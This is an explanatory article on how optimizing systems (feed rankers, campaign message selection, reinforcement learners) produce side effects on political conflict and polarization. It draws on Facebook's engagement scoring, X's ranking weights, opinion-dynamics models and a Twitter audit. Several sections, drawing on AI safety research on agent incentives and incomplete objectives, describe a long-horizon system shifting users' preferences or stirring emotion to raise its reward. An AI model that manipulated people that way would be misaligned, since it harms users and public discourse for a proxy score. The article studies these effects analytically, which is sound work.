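# Side effects of using optimizing systems to steer political and social outcomes

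## What does it mean to optimize a political or social outcome, and what is a side effect?

An optimizer is a system that searches possible actions for those that score highest on a given measure. Social media companies use optimizers to order the posts in a feed. Campaigns can use them to write messages that win votes, and governments can use them to set taxes or benefits. The measure is a number such as clicks, vote share or revenue. The system's actions also change things the number doesn't measure, including how much people trust one another and how they fight over politics. Researchers call these changes side effects.

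Facebook's News Feed is a well-documented case. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who then ran it, announced that the feed would give priority to posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions". Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company wanted to reverse that. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to report the point system behind the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Metz explains in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), and that the company then multiplied the total by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Insults could earn as many points as condolences,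 so before multipliers, a post with two five-word insults under it was worth 60 points, while a holiday photo with 50 likes was worth 50.

The fall in comments slowed, but Facebook's data scientists wrote in a memo that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. One Polish party's social media team told the company that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. That figure is the party's own estimate, and some of the other complaints came from publishers who had lost traffic. Facebook's spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes outside researchers who saw a shift late in 2018 but could not attribute it without access to the algorithm. The documents offer a plausible explanation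 of how the formula could have caused quarrels, and good evidence that insiders believed it did, but no measurement of how much hostility it added.

### Objectives, proxies and learning by reward

An optimizer's objective is the measure it is built to raise. Facebook's objective was the point total, a form of engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. The total was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. According to Metz, its designers tried to tie it to something of value by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. But Jenna Burrell of the research nonprofit Data & Society pointed out that the documents mention no questions about what people wrote in their posts and comments. A number built this way can reflect who replied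 to whom and at what length, but a change in tone doesn't affect it.

Somebody has to choose the objective, and choosing one for a whole society is political. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) calls it circular to treat that choice as apolitical, because a call for AI to make "better" decisions presupposes an agreed meaning of "better", which people can reach only by negotiating with one another. The economist Maximilian Kasy similarly starts with systems that maximize a reward in a society whose members have different interests and unequal power.

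Some optimizers also learn. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system is trained by trial and feedback and so learns the actions that bring the most reward over time. Suppose a feed works this way. The *state* is everything the system has on record about the user and the available posts at a given moment. The *action* is the post it shows next, and the *reward* is the points that follow. The *policy* is the rule that links each state to an action (a technical term, unrelated to government policy). The system adjusts this rule until it earns as much as possible of the sum

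r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the *horizon*, or how far into the future the system counts the reward its present action brings. With γ at 0, only the next reply matters. With γ near 1, the replies of next month matter too.

Mosseri's announcement described a simpler system that predicts which posts a user will interact with and places those higher. A ranker that does only this has a horizon of one post. A learner with a long horizon can also gain by showing posts that make the user more likely to reply to later ones. Changing what people want or believe so that they become easier to satisfy or predict is called preference shifting.

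### Three ways of steering

A feed steers people by choosing which posts they see. X (formerly Twitter), for example, favours posts that it predicts users will reply to. A feed also influences the people who write the posts, because publishers and political parties learn which posts spread widely.

A language model steers outcomes by writing what people read. It can write new sentences, true or false, and tailor them to individual readers.

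An algorithm that sets tax rates or benefits steers social outcomes by choosing the policy people live under. Taxpayers can't opt out of that policy the way users can close an app.

Feedback also arrives at different speeds. Comments appear within seconds, tax receipts over a year, and election results every few years. A campaign that wants to train a system on votes will therefore usually have to use a faster measure, such as stated voting intention, which adds another proxy. In all these settings, the effect that matters may also be invisible in any single output. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* argues that the danger to institutions comes from the aggregate effects of deployment, which fixing an individual model may not address. For example, a rule that raises spiteful posts in every feed can change what politicians choose to write, even though one such post at the top of one feed changes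 very little.

### Harm as aim, as means and as by-product

*Social Impact*, a textbook section on reinforcement learning, defines a side effect as an unintended result of an agent's action, such as a delivery robot spilling coffee on the carpet. "Unintended" is awkward when the agent is a ranking formula, which has no intentions, so a more workable definition is a change that an optimizer causes in something other than its objective.

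Saying that a system causes a side effect requires a baseline for comparison. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, compares the state an agent leaves behind with a baseline state. For a robot, the baseline can be the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. A feed has no such obvious baseline. Its effect on hostility may look large compared with a chronological feed but small compared with a world that has no feed but still has cable news, so a claim about side effects means little unless it specifies the baseline.

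With a baseline fixed, the relation between objective and harm can take several forms. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supply a way to tell them apart. They draw the situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their example a system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks, which are the objective. The test for any variable X is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the objective. If it does, the system may have what they call an instrumental control incentive over X, which they define by the condition

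E[U(Xᵈ)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the score under the best available policy, and U(Xᵈ) is the score if X responded as though the system had made some other decision d and nothing else changed except as a result. If the two expected scores differ, influencing X is a way to raise the score.

Harm is *intended* when it is the objective. If a group trained a system to maximize angry exchanges between two ethnic communities, those exchanges would be intended harm, not a side effect.

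Harm is a *means* when a system's actions cause it and it helps the system meet its objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. The emotion would help the system get more clicks, even though the objective includes only clicks.

In the *agnostic* case, the decision affects X, but X doesn't affect the objective. Suppose a feed makes people trust their neighbours less, and this distrust doesn't affect what they click. The system then ranks feeds by clicks alone, so one with slightly more clicks ranks higher however much distrust it causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this as implicit indifference. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. *Avoiding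 Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observes that designers have trouble identifying in advance the side effects that don't interfere with the assigned task.

An *unplanned benefit* has the same diagram as agnostic harm, except that people welcome the change. Social media use is correlated with greater political knowledge and participation, according to a review cited in an essay on platforms and conflict from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. If the feeds cause part of that correlation, they do so without anyone having to put civic knowledge into the formula. Amodei and colleagues note that a side effect everyone likes needs no prevention, but they expect side effects to be harmful on average because disruption moves the world away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. This argument is convincing for an office,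 whose occupants put the vase where they wanted it, but weaker for politics, where many people object to the status quo. Whether a political side effect is good or bad therefore has to be determined from evidence.

The Facebook case fits more than one of these categories. A quarrel in a comment thread earned points directly, so it was a means to that objective. Distrust that users still felt after leaving the site was an agnostic side effect, unless it also brought them back to comment. Making a user angrier tomorrow can be a means for a learner with a long horizon, but not for a ranker that scores one post at a time. Even where the chain exists, the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

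Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) warn in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a system with no incentive to influence some part of the world may still change it systematically while pursuing something else. Whether this is safe depends on how well that part of the world withstands pressure not aimed at it, a property they call stability. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically amid many influences, but they describe proving stability as an open challenge.

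"Agnostic" describes the objective, not the motives of the system's owner. Facebook's managers spoke publicly of well-being and privately also of falling engagement, but the formula would have ranked posts the same way under either motive. An owner's motives and knowledge can also change while the formula stays the same. Hagey and Horwitz report that by April 2020, staff had proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that the company take a fix for divisive and false content, already in use for civic and health posts, and extend it to other posts. According to an internal memo, he replied that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interaction score. An owner who knows of a side effect and keeps the objective has made a choice, even though the objective is still agnostic.

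### When conflict does damage

More conflict is not always harmful. The social psychologist Morton Deutsch, whom the Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes at length, wrote in 1969 that destructive conflict tends to expand and escalate until it no longer depends on what started it. The parties turn from persuasion to threats, coercion and deception. Pressure to agree grows within each camp, and militant leaders replace conciliatory ones. Constructive conflict, such as when two parties share a goal but disagree about the method, does not tend to escalate in this way.

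The political theorist Chantal Mouffe drew a related distinction in democratic theory, and hers allows for goals that cannot be reconciled. She distinguishes enemies, who try to destroy each other, from adversaries, who fight for their own position to win but recognize the other side's right to do the same. She holds that democracy needs a choice between real alternatives, so its institutions should turn enemies into adversaries without trying to end their disagreement. The essay combines the two accounts by defining *destructive conflict* as conflict that tends to escalate and in which people treat their opponents as enemies, and *constructive conflict* as disagreement over issues between opponents who accept each other as legitimate.

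There is a similar distinction between two kinds of polarization. *Issue polarization* is the distance between groups in their views on policy. *Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. A country can have high issue polarization and low affective polarization, in which case its elections will offer clear choices between parties whose voters get along. According to the essay, issue polarization becomes affective when people can no longer change their minds without losing relationships or an identity.

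An optimizer that lowered every sign of conflict could do harm, for example by hiding a justified protest. *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) therefore aims to make conflict more constructive rather than suppress it, an approach drawn from peacebuilding practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word differently, as some AI research does. It defines conflict as any outcome, in a setting where interests partly overlap, that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Under this definition, a strike that costs both sides money is a conflict, but a bitter argument that ends in an efficient deal is not.

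### What the surveys capture

The most common measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer. In the experiment reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), participants moved a slider from 0 ("very cold or unfavorable") to 100 ("very warm or favorable") to show how they felt about the other party. The question takes seconds to answer and works inside a feed, so researchers can measure feelings as people scroll. It doesn't measure the reasons for those feelings. The midpoint of 50, which the in-feed version labels "No feeling at all", also doesn't suit someone whose feelings are strong and mixed. And a question about "Republicans" leaves respondents to decide whether it means politicians or ordinary voters.

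Many researchers report the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and their warmth toward the other. This gap can mislead because it also shrinks when people like their own party less. Someone who rates their own party 90 and the other 30, and later rates them 70 and 30, has a gap that shrank from 60 to 40 but likes the other party no better. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) therefore uses warmth toward the other party as its main measure and the gap as a check. After conversations with a chatbot, participants' warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points, while warmth toward their own fell by about one. The gap narrowed from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans, mostly because participants felt warmer toward the other party.

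Party labels are another limitation, because people may resent those who disagree with them on abortion or immigration regardless of party. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) asks respondents to rate people who agree and people who disagree with a policy statement, and uses the lower of the two ratings. A respondent who only switches which group to dislike therefore shows no improvement. However, the measure ignores how attached people are to their own side.

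Measures of issue polarization have other limitations, and *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) calls measuring ideological polarization contentious. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) uses two measures in addition to the thermometer gap. Perceived issue polarization is how far apart respondents think the two parties stand, and it can fall when respondents correct a misunderstanding, even if nobody's views on the issues have changed. Attitude polarization tracks whether a person's own position on a scale of 0 to 100 moves away from the midpoint. The paper's definition subtracts the later position from the earlier one for anyone who starts below 50, so a person who moves from 40 to 70 scores as 30 points more moderate despite ending up twice as far from the midpoint.

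Warmth toward the other side also differs from willingness to harm it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay summarizes the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a large test of short online interventions that tracked eight outcomes, including partisan animosity, social distrust, support for undemocratic practices, and support for partisan violence. The interventions that reduced animosity most showed people sympathetic individuals from the other side or an identity that both sides share. Support for violence fell most when people learned what their opponents really believed or heard a member of the political elite endorse democratic norms. An experimenter who measured only warmth could therefore have picked the wrong intervention for reducing support for violence.

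Surveys depend on self-report and on who agrees to answer. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) instead estimates affective polarization from contentious online discussions, using a statistical model of how users behave toward each side. This method relies on public behavior rather than reported feelings, but it leaves out people who read and never post.

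## Why would a system that is indifferent to conflict cause more of it?

An optimizer that ignores conflict will still increase it if the highest-scoring actions tend to be more divisive than the alternatives, and will reduce it if they tend to be less divisive.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Suppose a campaign uses a language model to write N drafts of a message, estimates how many votes each would win, and sends the one with the highest estimate. Nobody scores the drafts for hostility. Let X be a draft's vote score and Y its hostility, both in standard deviations from the average draft (a standard deviation is roughly a typical distance from the average). Suppose also that X and Y follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions, with correlation r. A draft with vote score x then has an expected hostility of rx. The winner has the highest of N scores, so

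expected hostility of the winner = r × expected maximum of N draws

The expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 when N = 10, 2.51 when N = 100 and 3.24 when N = 1,000. If r = 0.3, the winning draft is therefore on average 0.46, 0.75 or 0.97 standard deviations more hostile than a typical draft. If r = −0.3, it is less hostile by the same amounts. If r = 0, it is on average as hostile as a typical draft, however many drafts the campaign tests.

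A correlation of 0.3 between hostility and vote scores is easy to overlook. Hostility accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores, and even with 100 drafts, the highest-scoring one is milder than average about one time in five. A campaign manager who checked a few messages could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong, although average hostility across thousands of messages had clearly risen.

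The formula doesn't fix the sign of r, so researchers have to measure it for each objective and audience. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect a positive r when the objective is engagement. Clicks and shares mostly record fast, emotional reactions, which are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgments. A system that learns to predict behaviour therefore learns mostly from these reactions, and anger at an opposing group is among those that posts trigger most reliably. Lerman's argument is a conceptual framework and presents no new data. The argument probably applies less well to votes, which people can think over for weeks, so r might be positive for a feed and negative for a campaign in the same country.

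### Indifference in a model of opinion

Selection explains which message goes out. Its effect on a population also depends on who receives it and whom they talk to. Computer scientists often study this with a model that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person i has an *innate opinion* sᵢ, which stays fixed, and an *expressed opinion* zᵢ, which changes in conversation. At every step, people replace their expressed opinion with an average of their own innate opinion and their neighbours' expressed opinions:

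zᵢ ← (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between i and j. The opinions settle at

z = (I + L)⁻¹s

where s and z list everyone's opinions and I is the identity matrix. L is the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each person's total tie strength on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else. Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, use two measures of discord that are common in this research. *Polarization* is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the mean opinion. *Disagreement* adds up the squared differences between people who share a tie, weighted by the strength of the tie.

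Suppose two people have innate opinions 0 and 1 and are connected by one tie of strength 1. They start by expressing those opinions. After one round of averaging both express 0.5, and after another they express 0.25 and 0.75. The swings keep shrinking, and the expressed opinions settle at 1/3 and 2/3. For any innate opinions s₁ and s₂, the expressed opinions settle at z₁ = (2s₁ + s₂)/3 and z₂ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/3.

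Suppose a campaign raises one person's innate opinion by 0.4, on a scale that continues past 1. If it persuades the person at 0, the expressed opinions become 0.60 and 0.80. If it persuades the person at 1, they become 0.47 and 0.93. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7 either way. In the first case, the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.20 and polarization falls by 64%. In the second, the gap grows to 0.47 and polarization nearly doubles.

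A campaign whose objective is the mean opinion has no basis for choosing between these outcomes. Chen and Rácz prove that this holds for a network of any size with two-way ties, because the mean expressed opinion always equals the mean innate opinion. The choice then depends on something outside the objective, most likely cost. If supporters are cheaper to reach and easier to move than opponents, the campaign will spend its budget on them and widen the gap between the two groups.

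With the same budget of 0.4, an attacker who wants conflict would always choose to persuade the person at 1. Chen and Rácz study such an attacker, who takes over k profiles and can give each any innate opinion between 0 and 1. They prove that the attacker does best by setting every profile it changes to one of the two extremes, and that polarization can rise by at most 3k. In a network of 1,000 people, where the highest possible polarization is 250, ten hijacked profiles could therefore add no more than 30. In their simulations, taking over the people closest to the average opinion often did nearly as much damage as choosing targets through a more careful search. Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, found that attackers who know only who is connected to whom can raise disagreement about as much as attackers who also know everyone's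 opinions.

### How much the objective matters

Researchers have also long studied the more ordinary aim of raising total support, which doesn't take discord into account. According to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), Gionis and colleagues showed that finding the best set of people to convert is computationally hard, but that choosing them one at a time, always adding the person who would raise support the most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

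In *A Viral Marketing-Based Model For Opinion Dynamics in Online Social Networks*, Tu and Neumann (2022) simulated campaigns on real social networks, where 0.5% of users start sharing a piece of content and others may pass it on. In an ordinary campaign, which is indifferent to conflict, everyone who takes in the content becomes more favourable. In a polarizing campaign, which is intended to divide people, those with innate opinions below the midpoint become less favourable instead. The table gives the range of changes in polarization across 14 networks.

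| What the campaign maximizes | Ordinary content | Content that backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Summed opinion | −5.3% to +3.2% | +2.7% to +38% |
| Reach | −5.3% to +3.2% | +5.2% to +59.6% |
| Polarization itself | +1.7% to +11.7% | +7.6% to +59.6% |

With ordinary content, campaigns that maximized the sum of people's opinions lowered polarization in 8 of the 14 networks. Tu and Neumann explain that a topic becomes less divisive when many people come to view it favorably. Campaigns that aimed to increase polarization raised it in all 14. A campaign's goal therefore makes a clear difference when the content is harmless.

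When content backfires, polarization rises under every objective, but in 13 of the 14 networks it rose less when the campaign maximized summed opinion than when it maximized reach. A likely reason is that repelling opponents lowers the sum of opinions but doesn't reduce the number of views. Using reach as a proxy for persuasion can therefore remove the original goal's incentive to avoid angering opponents.

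These percentages depend heavily on the set-up, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size. Tu and Neumann gave users random innate opinions, so friends in their networks agree no more than strangers do. The backfire reaction is also an assumption, and researchers dispute how often real people react that way.

To win an election, a candidate needs a majority, not a high average opinion. *Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the median, the opinion of the person in the middle, as the objective. In a network of American political blogs, adding about 11% more links was enough to move the median across the voting threshold without changing anyone's innate opinion. The median does not depend on how extreme the opinions on either side are. Suppose five voters hold opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, and anyone above 0.5 votes yes.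 A message that moves the middle voter to 0.55 wins the vote, even if it also pushes the two opponents down to 0 and 0.2. A campaign that counts only the majority treats this message as equal to one that leaves the opponents where they were.

### When a platform rewards agreement

Polarization can rise even when a system is set to minimize disagreement. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) adds a platform to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The platform adjusts how much users see of one another to minimize disagreement, on the assumption that people engage more with content they agree with. Users then update their opinions and the platform adjusts again, in repeated rounds.

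In the two-person example, a tie of strength w leaves a gap of 1/(1 + 2w) between the expressed opinions, and disagreement is w times the gap squared. At w = 1, the gap is 0.33 and disagreement is 0.11. If the platform halves the tie, each person hears less from the other and moves back toward their innate opinion. The gap widens to 0.50, disagreement rises to 0.125, and polarization more than doubles. Disagreement would have fallen to 0.06 if the opinions had stayed the same.

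Chitra and Musco ran the cycle on a Twitter network of 548 users who debated the 2013 Delhi elections and on a Reddit network of 556 users, keeping each user's total interaction constant. When the platform could change tie strengths by up to 50% (by a standard matrix measure), polarization rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. For changes smaller than 70%, disagreement on Reddit also rose, even though the platform was trying to reduce it.

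The 700-fold increase in polarization may still be moderate in absolute terms, because the Reddit users in the simulation began in almost complete agreement. With opinions measured from −1 to 1, polarization in a network of 556 people cannot exceed 556, so it must have started below about 0.8 to grow 700-fold. That corresponds to a typical distance of less than 0.04 from the average opinion.

Chitra and Musco call such a state *fragile consensus*, and they derive how it breaks. Take two camps of n people with innate opinions of −1 and 1, in which each person has on average c ties to the other camp. Polarization is then approximately

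2n / (2c + 1)²

It is under 1% of its maximum when each person has five cross-camp ties, and 4%, almost five times as much, when each has two. The formula doesn't include ties within a camp, so in this model a platform that removes contact across camps does harm no matter how many friends it adds within them.

That conclusion depends on people's views always moving toward the views they hear. If engagement comes from quarrels, as Lerman argues, a platform would show people more of their opponents, and in the Friedkin–Johnsen model that would bring their views closer together. The model cannot represent contact that makes people angrier. It also measures polarization as the spread of views, which is closer to issue polarization than to dislike of the other side.

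The model has some empirical support. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's view that it is the only framework of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. But Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, describe the validation as covering small and medium-sized groups, which are far smaller than a platform with millions of users.

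### What an objective leaves out

So far, there has been no consistent reason for an indifferent optimizer to increase or reduce conflict, but there is an argument that it will eventually do harm anyway. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot breaks a vase because the vase is in its way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a more general cause of harm, which is that the things people value compete for limited resources.

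In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but the objective includes only some of them. A constraint limits how much of the attributes is possible in total, so each one uses up some of the available room. One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because these are easier to measure.

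In a numerical example, revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.8 each, and none of the four can fall below zero. Total utility is 17.6. As the system raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, utility at first improves, peaking at 20 when all four attributes stand at 5. Anyone who evaluated the system at that point would call it a success. But its score is still rising, so it continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, by which time utility has fallen to 14.1.

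Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the system settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could score higher by lowering it slightly to make room for raising an attribute in the objective. They also show that optimizing any incomplete objective, by any method, pushes people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

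This applies to conflict only if social peace uses the same resources as the objective. It can in a feed, which has a limited number of places, so a post that starts a fight can take one from a post that would have informed people. But if trust between neighbours takes nothing away from a campaign's vote share, lowering that trust frees no resources for winning votes, and the proof does not apply. The theorem also describes optimization in the limit, so a campaign that tests a few dozen messages and ends on election day may stop while everyone is still better off.

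Early gains followed by losses are one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The best-of-N formula gives a milder version. If a proxy correlates at 0.5 with what people value, choosing the best of 100 options raises the proxy by 2.5 standard deviations and the real value by 1.25, so people still gain, but by less than the proxy does. A loss requires something more, such as the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which turns a helpful correlation into a harmful one as optimization continues. For the same reason, the correlation r measured among ordinary messages may not hold for extreme ones.

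The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, shows how using a measure can make it less reliable. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by past downloads. Songs that took an early lead became more visible and so got more downloads. The winners differed widely between identical versions of the site, and a song's quality, which the researchers measured in a separate control group, predicted its popularity poorly.

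Adding more to an objective doesn't always help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that give a little credit for a step on the way to the real goal. In its main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the system must then wait a long time before it can earn a similar reward again. Staying at the intermediate step gives a steady M/20. A system that maximizes its average reward therefore stays at that step and never reaches the goal. A campaign tool given some credit for online attention as well as for votes could similarly keep seeking attention without going on to win votes, even if the attention caused conflict.

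### Rivals who copy what wins

Political optimizers seldom act alone. Vote share is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a hostile message moves two percentage points of the vote from one party to its rival. A party that uses it alone gains two points. If the rival then copies it, the shares return to where they started, but voters get hostile messages from both sides. Each party does two points better by using the message whatever the other does, so neither has an incentive to stop on its own.

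Copying also widens the search. If ten campaigns each test 100 drafts on similar voters and all adopt the overall winner, they are in effect choosing from 1,000 drafts. With r = 0.3, the expected increase in hostility rises from 0.75 to 0.97 standard deviations for all ten campaigns. This requires a positive r. *Moloch's Bargain*, an experiment with language models competing for simulated votes, tests that assumption.

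Jalan and Papachristou (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, analyse a related contest within the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Some people in the network can misstate their innate opinion. They want the conversation to end near their true view, and they also want their neighbours to agree with them. In the two-person case, the true opinions are 0 and 1 and both aims count equally. If only the person at 1 is strategic, the best choice is to claim 1.2, and the expressed opinions become 0.4 and 0.8. If both are strategic, they claim −0.25 and 1.25 and end up at 0.25 and 0.75. The mean is 0.5, the same as if both had been honest, but the gap is 0.50 instead of 0.33, even though both would have preferred a narrower one. By their own standards, each is about 40% worse off than if both had been honest.

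Using data from Twitter, Reddit and political blogs, Jalan and Papachristou found that strategic users can raise polarization and disagreement significantly. But adding more strategic users sometimes reduced disagreement compared with honest reporting, because their efforts counteracted one another. Competition is therefore a reason to expect escalation, but the outcome also depends on the rivals' positions in the network.

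### When the argument fails

Side effects are small when optimization is weak. A campaign that picks the better of two drafts moves expected hostility by only 0.17 standard deviations at r = 0.3. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 adds 0.22 but requires ten times as much testing. Poor measurement also reduces the side effect. If a campaign's estimates correlate at only 0.5 with the votes a message would really win, and the errors are unrelated to hostility, the shift with 100 drafts drops from 0.75 to 0.38. The campaign also loses half of its intended gain, so it has a reason to improve its estimates, and the side effect will grow as it does.

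The damage also depends on how much the drafts vary, because the formula measures the shift in standard deviations of the candidate pool. If every draft is polite, even the most hostile one is polite, so a shift of 0.75 standard deviations does less damage than it would in a pool that includes slurs and threats.

Voters can also reverse the sign of r by punishing hostility. If enough of them turn away from a party that insults its opponents, hostile drafts score lower, the campaign tends to choose civil ones, and rivals copy civility for the same reason they would have copied insults. A rival can strengthen the penalty by showing a hostile message to people it was not meant for. But the penalty has to come from voters whose behaviour the campaign counts. Anger among people who would never have supported the party doesn't affect the scores unless it makes them more likely to vote and the campaign's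 estimates include turnout. The penalty also has to come in time to be measured, because a campaign that scores its drafts on voting intention the next morning will miss a backlash that takes a month to build.

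## What does ranking for engagement do to the content people see and produce?

Each time a user opens the app, a feed ranker selects from posts that other people have already written. Researchers have measured how these selections differ from a chronological feed. The effect of ranking on what people write is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from publishers and political parties describing their own behaviour.

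### How a ranker scores a post

For each candidate post, the ranker predicts how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction i, such as a like or a reply, and wᵢ is the weight of that reaction.

Suppose a ranking system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. A user has a 10% chance of liking a post about a library's new opening hours and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. A provocative post about the people who use the library has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.58. The provocative post appears first, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it, because replies make up 93% of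 its score.

Which of these two posts ranks first depends on how heavily replies are weighted relative to likes. The posts tie when a reply is worth four likes, and the calmer post ranks first when a reply is worth less. Engineers can therefore change how provocative a feed is by adjusting the weights, without changing any of the predictions.

### What a reply is worth on X

The figure of 27 comes from code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023. In the first version, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter then replaced these weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, a ratio of 27.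 Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that X left the published code unchanged until January 2026, so outsiders can't tell how long that ratio applied.

The ratio now appears to be lower. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that in August 2026 X released far more of its code, including the weights, but held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that release, puts a like at 0.5 and an ordinary reply at 5, a ratio of 10. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about a later release, puts a like at 0.708, which would make the ratio about 7 if an ordinary reply still has a weight of 5. These are informal readings of a large body of code, but any ratio above 4 still puts the provocative library post first.

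Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has also described the problem. He wrote in August 2026 that it was "no longer true" that the algorithm favoured replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as adding that the reply predictor had been the largest source of the ragebait people saw, because people who replied angrily were shown more of it, and that X had since adjusted the predictor to favour friends' posts. Bier had an interest in presenting the problem as solved, but less reason to invent it.

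A large weight can look more important than it is. JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past reactions, so rare reactions need large weights to affect the score. The August code gives a user's report of a post a weight of −234, which is 468 times the weight of a like. A small rise in the predicted chance of a report can therefore move a post down, but one actual report doesn't cancel 468 likes. With a reply worth ten likes, the library posts score 0.15 and 0.24, and the provocative one loses its lead if its predicted chance of being reported is higher than the other's by about one in 5,000. An engagement formula can therefore also rank provocative posts lower, provided that people report them instead of replying.

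Researchers can't tell what a feed shows from its published weights alone, because the probabilities being weighted come from models trained on users' past behaviour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. They have to collect real feeds to find out what a ranker promotes.

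### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each user. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the two sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the author's hostility and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

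Earlier studies had found that angry posts receive more engagement, but people might have chosen to follow angry accounts. Comparing the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds for the same user controls for that choice. The table shows how much engagement ranking changed each outcome from the chronological baseline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
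| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
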